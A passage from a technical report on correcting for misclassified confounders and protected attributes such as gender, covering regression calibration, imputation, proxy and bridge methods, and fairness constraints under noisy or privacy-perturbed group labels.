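Nab and colleagues tried the analysis on a comparison of two kinds of blood-pressure drug, diuretics and beta blockers, in 1,409 participants of a US health survey. The confounder was being overweight, judged from self-reported height and weight. Diuretics appeared to lower systolic pressure by 3.52 mm Hg more than beta blockers. With sensitivity and specificity between 0.90 and 0.98, the formula gave an average bias of −0.31, so the corrected difference would be about 3.2. The survey had also measured participants' height and weight, and adjusting for the measured values gave 3.59. The analysis therefore correctly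 showed that the errors mattered little, but it got the direction of the bias wrong. They count the two results as agreeing because both changes are small. Both changes are also much smaller than the confidence interval, which is more than four units wide.

Misclassification matters far more in the "bestie" example. The table shows the gap a linear model would attribute to the word under different assumptions about symmetric errors in gender.

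| Assumed share of wrong labels | Corrected gap for "bestie" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 15% | 7 points |
| 20% (true) | 0 points |
| 23% | −7 points |

A researcher who knows only that the error rate lies between 15% and 23% cannot tell whether the word's true association with smoking is positive or negative. Rates above about 24% are impossible because they would imply a negative number of women among the non-smokers who don't use the word. Bias analysis therefore produces a range of possible classifiers, and someone still has to choose one.

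*Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder*, the published version of the same work, describes an exception in which errors do no harm. If a doctor prescribes based on what the record says, adjusting for the record is enough, even when the record is wrong. The same applies to text when software fills in "Mr" or "Ms" from a database. Those words depend on recorded gender, not true gender, so adjusting for recorded gender removes their confounding.

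### Predicted probabilities and Berkson error

Regression calibration replaces the recorded attribute with its expected true value. In the "bestie" example, 80% of people recorded as women are women, so they all get the value 0.8, and everyone recorded as a man gets 0.2. The smoking rate is 82% among people recorded as women and 58% among people recorded as men. Dividing this 24-point gap by the 0.6 difference in the new variable gives a slope of 40 points, which is the true difference in smoking rates between women and men.

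This works because true gender, z, equals a calibrated probability, q, plus a deviation that is uncorrelated with q. Statisticians call this Berkson error, the reverse of classical error. Therefore cov(z,q) = var(q), so in a linear model the slope of y on q equals the slope of y on z. The correlation between y and q is still too small, because q varies less than z.

However, this calibration leaves the spurious 14-point gap for "bestie" unchanged, because the new variable is just recorded gender on another scale. To remove the gap, the calibration must also take account of the other features. Among people recorded as women, the value should be 0.92 for those who use the word and 0.57 for those who don't; among people recorded as men, it should be 0.43 and 0.08. With these values, the model estimates the full 40-point gap for gender and no gap for "bestie".

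The probabilities must be accurate in the main data. The target must also be unrelated to anything else used to estimate them, once the model accounts for true gender and the words. The record must add information that the words don't contain, or a flexible model cannot separate the two, as Kurbucz's analysis showed for gender guessed from the same tweets.

Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, adapts regression calibration to variables that an AI program has extracted from medical records. The company that sells the data has usually checked a sample against the original records but does not share that sample. Sondhi proposes that the company publish a matrix showing how well all the extracted variables together predict each true one. Researchers can then correct a finished analysis by multiplying its coefficients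 by a matrix computed from the published one. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough, because two programs with identical accuracy scores can cause different biases if their errors relate differently to the other variables.

He tested this in simulations with the Cox model, which relates a person's characteristics to the time until an event such as death. One binary variable had a true coefficient of 0.50 and was recorded correctly for 76% of people. Uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.26 on average, and corrected ones by 0.015. The typical error fell less, from 0.26 to 0.15, because the correction made the estimates more variable. The method is less suited to binary variables because it predicts the true value with a straight line, which can go below 0 or above 1. When the extraction errors departed even mildly from his assumptions, the 95% confidence intervals for the two binary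 variables contained the true value only 88% of the time.

A few hundred checked records are too few to estimate, without a penalty, how thousands of words jointly predict gender. Sondhi warns that a penalty biases the calibration, so for a text classifier one would have to summarise the words first.

### Using a sample with the true attribute

If the checked sample comes from the main data and includes the target, the researcher can treat the true attribute as missing for everyone else and fill it in by multiple imputation, as Shaw and Shepherd recommend. The researcher uses the checked sample to model the true attribute from the recorded attribute, the target and the features, then randomly draws a value for each unchecked person from that person's predicted probabilities. The researcher fits the main model to the completed data, repeats the process several times and combines the results.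 For a classifier, this could mean averaging the predictions of the fitted models.

Like correlation matching, multiple imputation uses the target as evidence about the attribute. But it estimates the relation from people whose attribute is known, and it can handle errors that depend on the target. It needs a sample chosen by a known random rule and a sound imputation model. Leaving "bestie" out of that model would make the imputed gender too weakly related to the word, so some of the confounding would remain. Including thousands of words would again require more checked labels than most researchers have.

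Shaw and Shepherd also had the opposite problem. In a synthetic version of their health records, recorded sex was wrong for 3 of 996 children. The standard software dropped recorded sex as a predictor because it was too closely related to true sex, so Shaw and Shepherd treated the unchecked records of sex as correct.

Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data if every part of its model is right. A flexible version makes weaker assumptions about the errors but is hard to use with more than two or three variables, so it is unsuitable for text.

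Murali, Barnatchez and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference with Multiple Misclassified Exposures*, do not model the errors at all. They studied how two kinds of lung bacteria affect breathing in 651 patients with cystic fibrosis. Doctors can detect the bacteria accurately in sputum or less accurately with a throat swab. According to sputum tests, one species reduced lung function by 7.88 percentage points; according to swabs, by only 1.68. The method takes its estimate from the accurate tests and uses the swabs only to reduce random error:

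1. Estimate the effect from swabs among patients who had both tests.
2. Estimate it from swabs among patients who had only a swab.
3. Treat the difference between the two as chance, since both estimates have the same bias, and subtract a suitable multiple of it from the sputum estimate.

Murali and colleagues correct the effect of a misclassified exposure. Their method allows the errors to depend on the outcome, provided they do so in the same way in both groups of patients. Applying the idea to a classifier would require starting from a model trained only on people whose true gender is known, and that model might be poor with thousands of words as predictors.

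### Small external samples and large datasets

Economists can often check the accuracy of their labels only on a small external sample that contains none of their other variables. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) propose two corrections for regressions on machine-generated variables. One estimates the bias and subtracts it, and the other fits the regression and the generated variable jointly.

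Such corrections can matter even when fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, because in a large dataset even a small bias can exceed the sampling error. In the balanced smoking example, an error rate of 1% reduces the gap from 80 points to 78.4. With 100,000 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78.0 to 78.8, which excludes the true value of 80.

Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, tried to obtain correct intervals by bootstrapping, which means re-estimating a model on many simulated versions of the data. An ordinary bootstrap treats the recorded labels as correct, so it cannot reproduce the bias from mislabeling. They prove that treating the recorded labels as true and adding new errors to them also generally fails, unless the true label is unrelated to the other variables in the regression. That exception does not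 cover a mislabeled confounder, which is by definition related to those variables.

Their own method draws a true label and a recorded label together for each simulated person, so that the simulated error rates match the estimated ones. The true label can be related to the other variables, but the theory assumes that the labelling errors are, on average, unrelated to them. Errors at a constant rate within each gender violate this assumption, because women use "bestie" more often than men, and people recorded as the wrong gender use it as often as others of their true gender. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the spurious weight on "bestie", although the method could suit a label that is only weakly related to the rest of the model.

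### Two independent records

A second record of the attribute can reveal the error rates even when the true values are unknown. Suppose two sources each mislabel 20% of people, independently. They will disagree about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of people. A researcher who sees this disagreement, and knows that both sources have the same error rate for women and men, can calculate the 20% error rate from it.

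*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) credits Kuroki and Pearl with the general result, published in 2014. Under certain conditions, several noisy measurements of a confounder reveal its error rates, which then go into matrix adjustment. In a linear model one can skip the error rates altogether. With z″ for the second record,

weight on x = [cov(x,y)cov(z′,z″) − cov(y,z′)cov(x,z″)] / [var(x)cov(z′,z″) − cov(x,z′)cov(x,z″)]

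In the "bestie" example, this gives the word a weight of zero. Pearl's 2012 text prints the formula with cov(z′,z″) and cov(x,z″) swapped, which would leave the word with a spurious weight.

The critical assumption is that the two sources make independent errors. If both are wrong about the same 10% of people and each is also wrong about a different 10%, they disagree about only 20%. A researcher who assumed independence would estimate each source's error rate at 11% instead of 20% and correct too little. A first name and a profile photograph might make fairly independent errors. A guess from the tweets that the classifier already uses would again add no information beyond the words. Pearl notes that some linear models tolerate certain dependencies, for instance when one record is directly linked to the feature and the other to the target.

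Canen and Enamorado, whose reanalysis of German parliamentary speeches is discussed above, create the second measurement from the data they already have. They split the documents at random into two halves and match each document in one half with the most similar document in the other. They then use the match's prediction as an instrument for the document's own prediction. An instrument is a variable related to the true value but not to the error, so it can isolate the part of the prediction that reflects the true value.

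In simulations with little noise, the correction was less accurate than ordinary regression with 5,000 documents but about twice as accurate with 50,000. It barely helped when all the predictions shared an error. At medium noise, the typical error was 0.92 with the correction and 1.01 without it, for a true coefficient of −2. Shared errors are likely in practice, because a single gender classifier that misclassifies a phrase will do so in both halves.

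The method also assumes that errors average zero whatever the true value is, which can hold for a continuous score but not for a binary label. In the balanced smoking example, even a perfectly independent second record would give a gender gap of 80/0.6 = 133 points. The method would still correct for confounding, because the instrument gets the scale of gender wrong but the weights on the other features, such as "bestie", don't depend on that scale. Matching documents by their words fails because the match's prediction depends on much the same words the classifier already uses.

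### Prediction when a hidden confounder shifts

The methods described so far try to remove the confounder's influence. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) instead look for the best predictor for a new, unlabeled population in which the distribution of a hidden confounder has changed. Their bridge function assigns a number to each value of a noisy measurement so that these numbers have the same average as the target.

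Suppose that 90% of women and 50% of men smoke everywhere, that gender records are wrong for 20% of people, and that nobody knows this error rate. In one town, 50% of people are recorded as women and 70% smoke. In another, the figures are 32% and 58%. The bridge assigns m₁ to people recorded as women and m₀ to people recorded as men, so

0.50m₁ + 0.50m₀ = 0.70

0.32m₁ + 0.68m₀ = 0.58

The solution is m₁ = 1.03 and m₀ = 0.37. These are not smoking rates, since m₁ is above 1, but their average gives the correct smoking rate in a third town with any mix of women and men. The calculation is a form of matrix adjustment that uses a second population instead of the error rates. If the model includes features, one solves for a separate bridge at each value of x.

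The researcher must observe the features and the noisy measurement in the new population, but doesn't need the target. The method of Tsai and colleagues requires at least as many labelled populations as the hidden confounder has categories, and a measurement with at least as many possible values. One population is enough if the researcher also observes an intermediate variable through which the features affect the target, such as a radiologist's description of an X-ray. If the confounder is continuous, no finite number of populations guarantees a correct answer, although two worked well in their experiments.

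The method corrects predictions when the share of women changes, but it assumes that the smoking rates of women and men stay the same. Confounding shift changes those rates, so the bridge would fail even with perfect gender records, unless some other hidden variable explains the change and the researcher has a noisy measurement of that variable.

Bridge functions also require the measurement to distinguish all values of the confounder. A tool that gives the same mixture of labels to two ethnic groups, for example, cannot tell them apart. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) deals with this by treating such groups as one class. If the labelled populations differ enough in their mix of these classes, the method can still find the best predictor. It had lower errors than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data. It too assumes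 that only the mix of the hidden confounder changes.

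## Fairness constraints with misclassified attributes

So far, this report has considered recording an attribute to keep a classifier accurate when the attribute's association with the target changes. Many researchers instead record gender or ethnicity to make a classifier treat groups equally. They train it under a fairness constraint, which limits how much its predictions may differ between groups. Errors in the recorded attribute undermine both aims, which can conflict with each other.

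Suppose that 90% of women and 50% of men smoke, and that a classifier relying only on words such as "lighter" flags 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers of either gender. It flags 74% of women and 50% of men. If the share of women who smoke fell to 10%, it would flag 26% of women and still be right about 80% of people. The classifier is robust to this change, but it does not flag equal shares of women and men. A researcher could equalise the shares in the training data by making the classifier use gendered words to clear about a third of the women it flags. After the change in smoking rates, that classifier would flag about 18% of women and 50% of men, a wider gap than the original classifier's.

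Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions across groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement, compares these shares only among people whose target is positive. The "lighter" classifier misses demographic parity by 24 percentage points but meets equal opportunity exactly, because it flags 80% of smokers of each gender. In practice, researchers allow a small gap, called the tolerance and written τ below.

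### Rescaling the tolerance

In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) worked out what a constraint on recorded groups implies for the true groups. In their mixing model, a share *a* of the people recorded as women are men, and a share *b* of those recorded as men are women. In the earlier notation, *a* is 1 − PPV and *b* is 1 − NPV. The model assumes nondifferential errors.

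Let q₁ be the share of true women whom a classifier flags and q₀ the share of true men. The earlier formula for the attenuation of a rate difference then applies, with the classifier's prediction in place of the target:

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × (q₁ − q₀)

The factor is the same for every classifier, so a true gap of at most τ is equivalent to a measured gap of at most (1 − a − b)τ. One line of the published derivation has the two gaps the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct. It leads to a short procedure:

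1. Estimate a and b.
2. Multiply the tolerance by 1 − a − b.
3. Run any fair training method that accepts a tolerance, using the recorded attribute.

In a dataset of 500 women and 500 men, 20% of each group are recorded as the other sex, and a classifier flags 60% of the women and 40% of the men. It flags 56% of the people recorded as women and 44% of those recorded as men, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 12, or 0.6 of its size. The classifier appears to meet a tolerance of 15 points, but it fails when the tolerance is rescaled to 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the factor is 0.32, and the same 20-point gap would appear as about 6.

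The factor for equal opportunity must be calculated separately, using only people whose target is positive. In the balanced smoking example, 10 of the 370 smokers recorded as women are men, and 90 of the 130 recorded as men are women. The factor is 1 − 0.03 − 0.69 = 0.28, less than half the factor of 0.6 for demographic parity with the same labels. A researcher who wanted a true gap of at most 10 points and used 0.6 by mistake would allow a measured gap of 6 points, which corresponds to a true gap of 21 points.

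A tolerance of zero needs no rescaling, since zero times any factor is zero. With unlimited data, equal rates in two recorded groups imply equal rates in the true groups. In a sample the rates are estimates, and dividing the measured gap by the factor magnifies its error. With 1,000 people and rates near 50%, the standard error of the true gap is 5.3 points in the balanced example, compared with 3.2 if the labels were correct. For the 5% group it is 14 points instead of 7. A measured gap of exactly zero would therefore be weak evidence of how that small group is treated.

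Lamy and colleagues tested the procedure on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,918 people with criminal convictions, with reoffending as the target and race as the protected attribute. They flipped 15% of the race labels and measured fairness with the correct ones. Rescaling brought the true gap close to the chosen tolerance, with a slightly higher error rate than training on correct labels. When they ignored the label errors, the gap far exceeded the tolerance. A third approach, which first tried to correct individual labels, lost much more accuracy.

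These tests gave the method the true error rates. In another test, on law students' bar exam results, the method still worked when the assumed rate was somewhat wrong. The researchers suggest estimating the rates from the noisy data alone, but such estimators need extra assumptions, usually that some people's features almost certainly reveal their group. Checking the true group of a sample of people is safer and would also show whether the mixing model holds. If a program guesses race from surname and address, the measured gap can exceed the true one, and rescaling would then tighten a constraint that was already too strict.

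### Rewriting the constraints with known error rates

With three or more groups, no single factor relates the observed gaps to the true ones, because misclassification can shrink some gaps and widen others. In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead estimate each true group's rate and apply the fairness constraint to those estimates. As in matrix adjustment, they invert the misclassification matrix, but they apply the inverse to the classifier's predictions.

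In the 60% and 40% example, the classifier flags 280 recorded women and 220 recorded men. Inverting the matrix gives (0.8 × 280 − 0.2 × 220)/0.6 = 300 true women, or 60% of the 500, and 200 true men. Celis and colleagues constrain the ratio of the lowest group's rate to the highest, a common legal measure with a threshold of 0.8. The recorded ratio is 0.79, just below the threshold, while the true ratio is 0.67.

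Estimating the rates also makes other constraints possible, such as requiring the share of flagged people who don't smoke to be equal for women and men. A rescaled tolerance for this constraint can't be calculated before training, because the mixture of true genders among flagged people depends on whom the classifier flags. But the matrix can be applied during training to the current classifier's predictions.

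The method assumes that the error rates are known, that they depend only on the true group, and that the records are right for more than half of each group. It also assumes that the best fair classifier gives positive predictions to a reasonable number of people in every group. Under these assumptions, if the sample is large enough, then with high probability the trained classifier's training loss is no higher than the best fair classifier's, and its true ratio falls short of the target by at most a chosen slack. If the assumed error rates are wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest mistake, at least for two groups and demographic parity.

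With ten features, 20% wrong labels and moderate values for the other constants, a sample is "large enough" for the published bound to give any guarantee only if it exceeds 100 billion people. The experiments are more informative about performance at practical sample sizes. For the Adult dataset, where the target is an income above $50,000, Celis and colleagues recorded 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women. For COMPAS, they used three racial groups, with more errors in one group than in the others. A dash means the method cannot handle three groups.

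| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, ratio between sexes | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, lowest ratio between races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 0.31 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Constraint on recorded groups, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.86 |
| Rescaled tolerance, 10 points | 78% | 0.69 | – | – |
| Rescaled tolerance, 4 points | 67% | 0.85 | – | – |
| Rescaled tolerance, 1 point | 35% | 0.99 | – | – |
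| Rewritten constraints, target 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 | 66% | 0.73 |
| Rewritten constraints, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 | 55% | 0.91 |

On Adult, the rewritten constraints gave a better compromise than rescaling did. The abstract calls the loss of accuracy minimal, which is hard to accept for the stricter target. Only 24% of people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would also be right 76% of the time. On COMPAS, the classifier was right 55% of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 53% of the time.

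The ratios also look better than they are, because the researchers measured them on test data with the same labelling errors. With these error rates, a recorded ratio of 0.85 corresponds to a true ratio of about 0.77. The results also varied a lot between repetitions. The reported standard errors were 0.15 and 0.24 for the two Adult ratios with a target of 0.9, so even the advantage over ignoring the labelling errors is uncertain.

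### Guarding against errors of unknown form

Sometimes a researcher can put an upper limit on the share of wrong labels but knows nothing about who has them. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) addresses this case with distributionally robust optimisation, which requires the fairness constraint to hold for every population that could plausibly lie behind the records, meaning every one within a certain total variation distance of the recorded group. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any single event. If recorded groups are as large as the true ones and at most 20% of each group's labels are wrong, the distance is at most 0.2, whoever the mislabelled people are.

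A classifier that satisfies the robust constraint also satisfies the original one on the true groups, even if the errors depend on the target. In the earlier example, differential errors made two groups with equal rates appear to differ by 20 points. The robust calculation allows for an error of up to 20 points in each group's rate, so its range of possible gaps, from −20 to 60, includes the true value of zero.

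The robust calculation also guards against errors that did not happen. If a classifier flags 50% of both recorded groups and the errors are random, its true gap is zero, but the calculation still allows for a gap of 40 points. A strict tolerance may leave only classifiers that make nearly the same prediction for everyone. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* describes the bound as one that "may be rather conservative" and offers an alternative for researchers who have a second dataset with both true and recorded groups. The alternative uses that dataset to give each person a probability of belonging to each true group, and guards only against probabilities that are consistent with both datasets. When Celis and colleagues ran this version on COMPAS with three racial groups, it scored 56% accuracy and a lowest ratio of 0.89. Their own method scored about the same with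 the stricter target, although the alternative was set up to equalise false positive rates instead.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend the robust approach to rankings in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They calculate it separately for each pairing of groups, such as positive cases from women and negative cases from men, and try to keep each result close to the overall AUC. Labelling errors affect a larger share of pairs than of individuals. If 20% of group labels are wrong and the errors are independent, 36% of pairs contain at least one wrong label.

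They prove that if no pairing's AUC exceeds the overall AUC in the recorded groups, then none exceeds it by more than the total variation bound in the true groups. This limits only how far a pairing can rise above the overall AUC, so with a bound of 0.02, a pairing that makes up 5% of all pairs could still fall 0.38 below it. Their robust training aims to remove the excess in the true groups altogether, which would also rule out any shortfall, because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the pairings' AUCs.

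The table shows the largest gap between any pairing's AUC and the overall AUC on the Adult data, in percentage points, after flipping some of the gender labels.

| Method | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Constraint on the gaps between groups | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Maximising the lowest group AUC | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Robust method | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

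The robust method had the smallest gap throughout, and its overall AUC was about 1 to 1.4 points lower than without a constraint. But the results don't show that it solves a problem caused by labelling errors. Wu and colleagues write that the other methods get worse as noise increases, whereas in these figures they barely change. When half the labels were flipped at random, recorded gender contained no information about true gender, yet all three fairness methods still halved the gap. Something else in their training must have produced most of the improvement.

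The method also needs a bound on the error. For photographs and videos of faces, Wu and colleagues estimated one with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They checked whether each image was closer to a description that included its recorded gender than to one that excluded it, and concluded that 2% of the labels were wrong. In support, they report that the fairness gap was smallest when they set the bound to 2% rather than 1%, 3%, 4% or 5%. This shows that 2% was a good setting for training, but it isn't evidence of the true error rate, which nobody knows for these data.

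### Noise tests from 2026

Most fair training methods assume correct protected-attribute labels, and two recent studies measured how much worse they perform without them. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's internal representation into two parts. One part absorbs information about gender, and the classifier uses only the other. The researchers tested the method on photographs of celebrities, using a label for attractiveness as the target. Without any constraint, the share of positive predictions differed by 52.8 percentage points between women and men. The table gives the gap after the researchers flipped or removed some of the gender labels used in training.

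| Share of gender labels affected | Gap when they are wrong | Gap when they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 53.1 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| 70% | – | 46.5 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, the method kept 71% of its improvement, and with 30% wrong it kept none. Randomly shuffled labels gave a gap of 53.4 points, so here, unlike in the AUC experiments, the improvement clearly came from the labels. Average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose from 80.4 with correct labels to 85.5 with 30% wrong.

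Attenuation probably explains much of the collapse. The training penalty measures the dependence between the representation and recorded gender, and for a binary attribute this measure is proportional to a squared covariance. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies it by 0.8² = 0.64, and flipping 30% multiplies it by 0.4² = 0.16, while the reward for predicting the target stays the same. Shkabrii and colleagues did not change any settings to compensate. A stronger penalty might recover part of the loss, as a tighter tolerance does.

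Wrong labels did much more damage than missing ones, and having 10% of labels wrong was about as harmful as having 30% missing. Removing doubtful labels could therefore help here if it catches most of the errors. People without a gender label still help train the classifier to predict the target, whereas Landeiro and Culotta's confidence threshold discards them. However, the test removed labels at random, and people whose gender is hard to guess are not a random sample.

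The second study found much smaller losses. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, flipped the recorded sex of 20% of the training examples in Adult and tested on correct labels, in 100 random samples of 20,000 people. Their method adds a penalty when the classification loss differs between groups. All the methods trained linear classifiers. The fairness ratio compares the worst-treated group with the best-treated one and has a best value of 1. The last two columns give the share of samples in which a statistical test found that the classifier identified high earners at different rates among women and men.

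| Method | Fairness ratio, correct labels | Fairness ratio, 20% flipped | Unequal rates found, correct labels | Unequal rates found, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.833 | 0.833 | 76% | 76% |
| Penalty on differences in loss | 0.953 | 0.946 | 8% | 13% |
| Limit on covariance with sex | 0.948 | 0.947 | 6% | 8% |
| Fair empirical risk minimisation | 0.927 | 0.905 | 20% | 33% |
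| Reductions approach | 0.939 | 0.903 | 12% | 33% |

The first two fairness methods lost almost none of their improvement. The theory predicts this for the covariance limit if the limit was close to zero, since zero needs no rescaling. Dentcheva and Tian tried several settings for each rival method and reported the best, which may well have been a strict one. The reductions approach lost about a third of its improvement. Lamy and colleagues used a modified version of the same approach in their experiments, so a rescaled tolerance might have prevented some of this loss.

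When the attribute was race, with three groups, the new method's ratio barely changed (0.876 to 0.874), but the share of samples with detectably unequal rates rose from 10% to 18%. All of these errors were random flips, and neither study tested labels guessed from names, faces or text.

### Noise added for privacy

Random flips are realistic in one situation, when somebody adds them on purpose. In randomised response, a survey technique introduced by Stanley Warner, chance determines whether each person reports the true answer or a false one, so no single answer is incriminating. According to *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024), this appeals to people who collect data for machine learning because each person's data are scrambled before collection, so nobody has to trust the organisation that stores them.

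The strength of the protection is a number, ε. Under ε-local differential privacy, no report can be more than e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. If everyone's gender flips with probability ρ, the largest such ratio is (1 − ρ)/ρ. Setting it to at most e^ε gives the rule that Lamy and colleagues state:

ρ ≥ 1/(e^ε + 1)

The 15% flip rate in their COMPAS experiment corresponds to an ε of 1.73. The next table shows the consequences for two groups of equal size.

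| Privacy level ε | Labels flipped | Share of the gap that remains | Sample needed to match 1,000 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 91% | 1,220 |
| 1.73 | 15% | 70% | 2,040 |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 4,700 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% | 16,700 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 5% | 401,000 |

Noise added for privacy is the easiest kind of error to correct. Whoever adds it knows its rate and can publish that rate with the data, and the flips are nondifferential by design because they depend only on chance. A researcher can therefore rescale the tolerance without a checked sample, or use the same rates in matrix adjustment to reduce confounding. Rescaling also preserves privacy because it doesn't require guessing anyone's true attribute. Deleting the attribute would protect privacy too, but then nobody could train under the constraint or check the gap. Lamy and colleagues credit *Fair Learning with Private Demographic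 Data* (Mozannar et al., 2020) with a two-step method that needs less data than theirs and handles more than two groups, but works only for noise added for privacy.

This protection requires the tightest tolerance for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 15% of all attribute labels are flipped, only 23% of its recorded members belong to it, and the recorded gap is 22% of the true gap. A tolerance of 10 points on the true gap therefore becomes 2.2 points on the recorded gap.

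At a given ε, adding categories also makes the reported attributes less accurate. *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023) uses a version of randomised response that treats each combination of sensitive attributes as one of k categories. People report their true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), which is about 40% with five categories and an ε of 1. The misclassification matrix still has an inverse, but Celis and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, because it requires records to be right more than half the time.

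Deliberate flips add to any errors already in the records. If 10% of the labels in a balanced dataset were wrong before 15% of them were flipped for privacy, the measured gap is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the true gap. A researcher who corrects only for the published rate would assume 70% and accept a true gap a quarter larger than intended.
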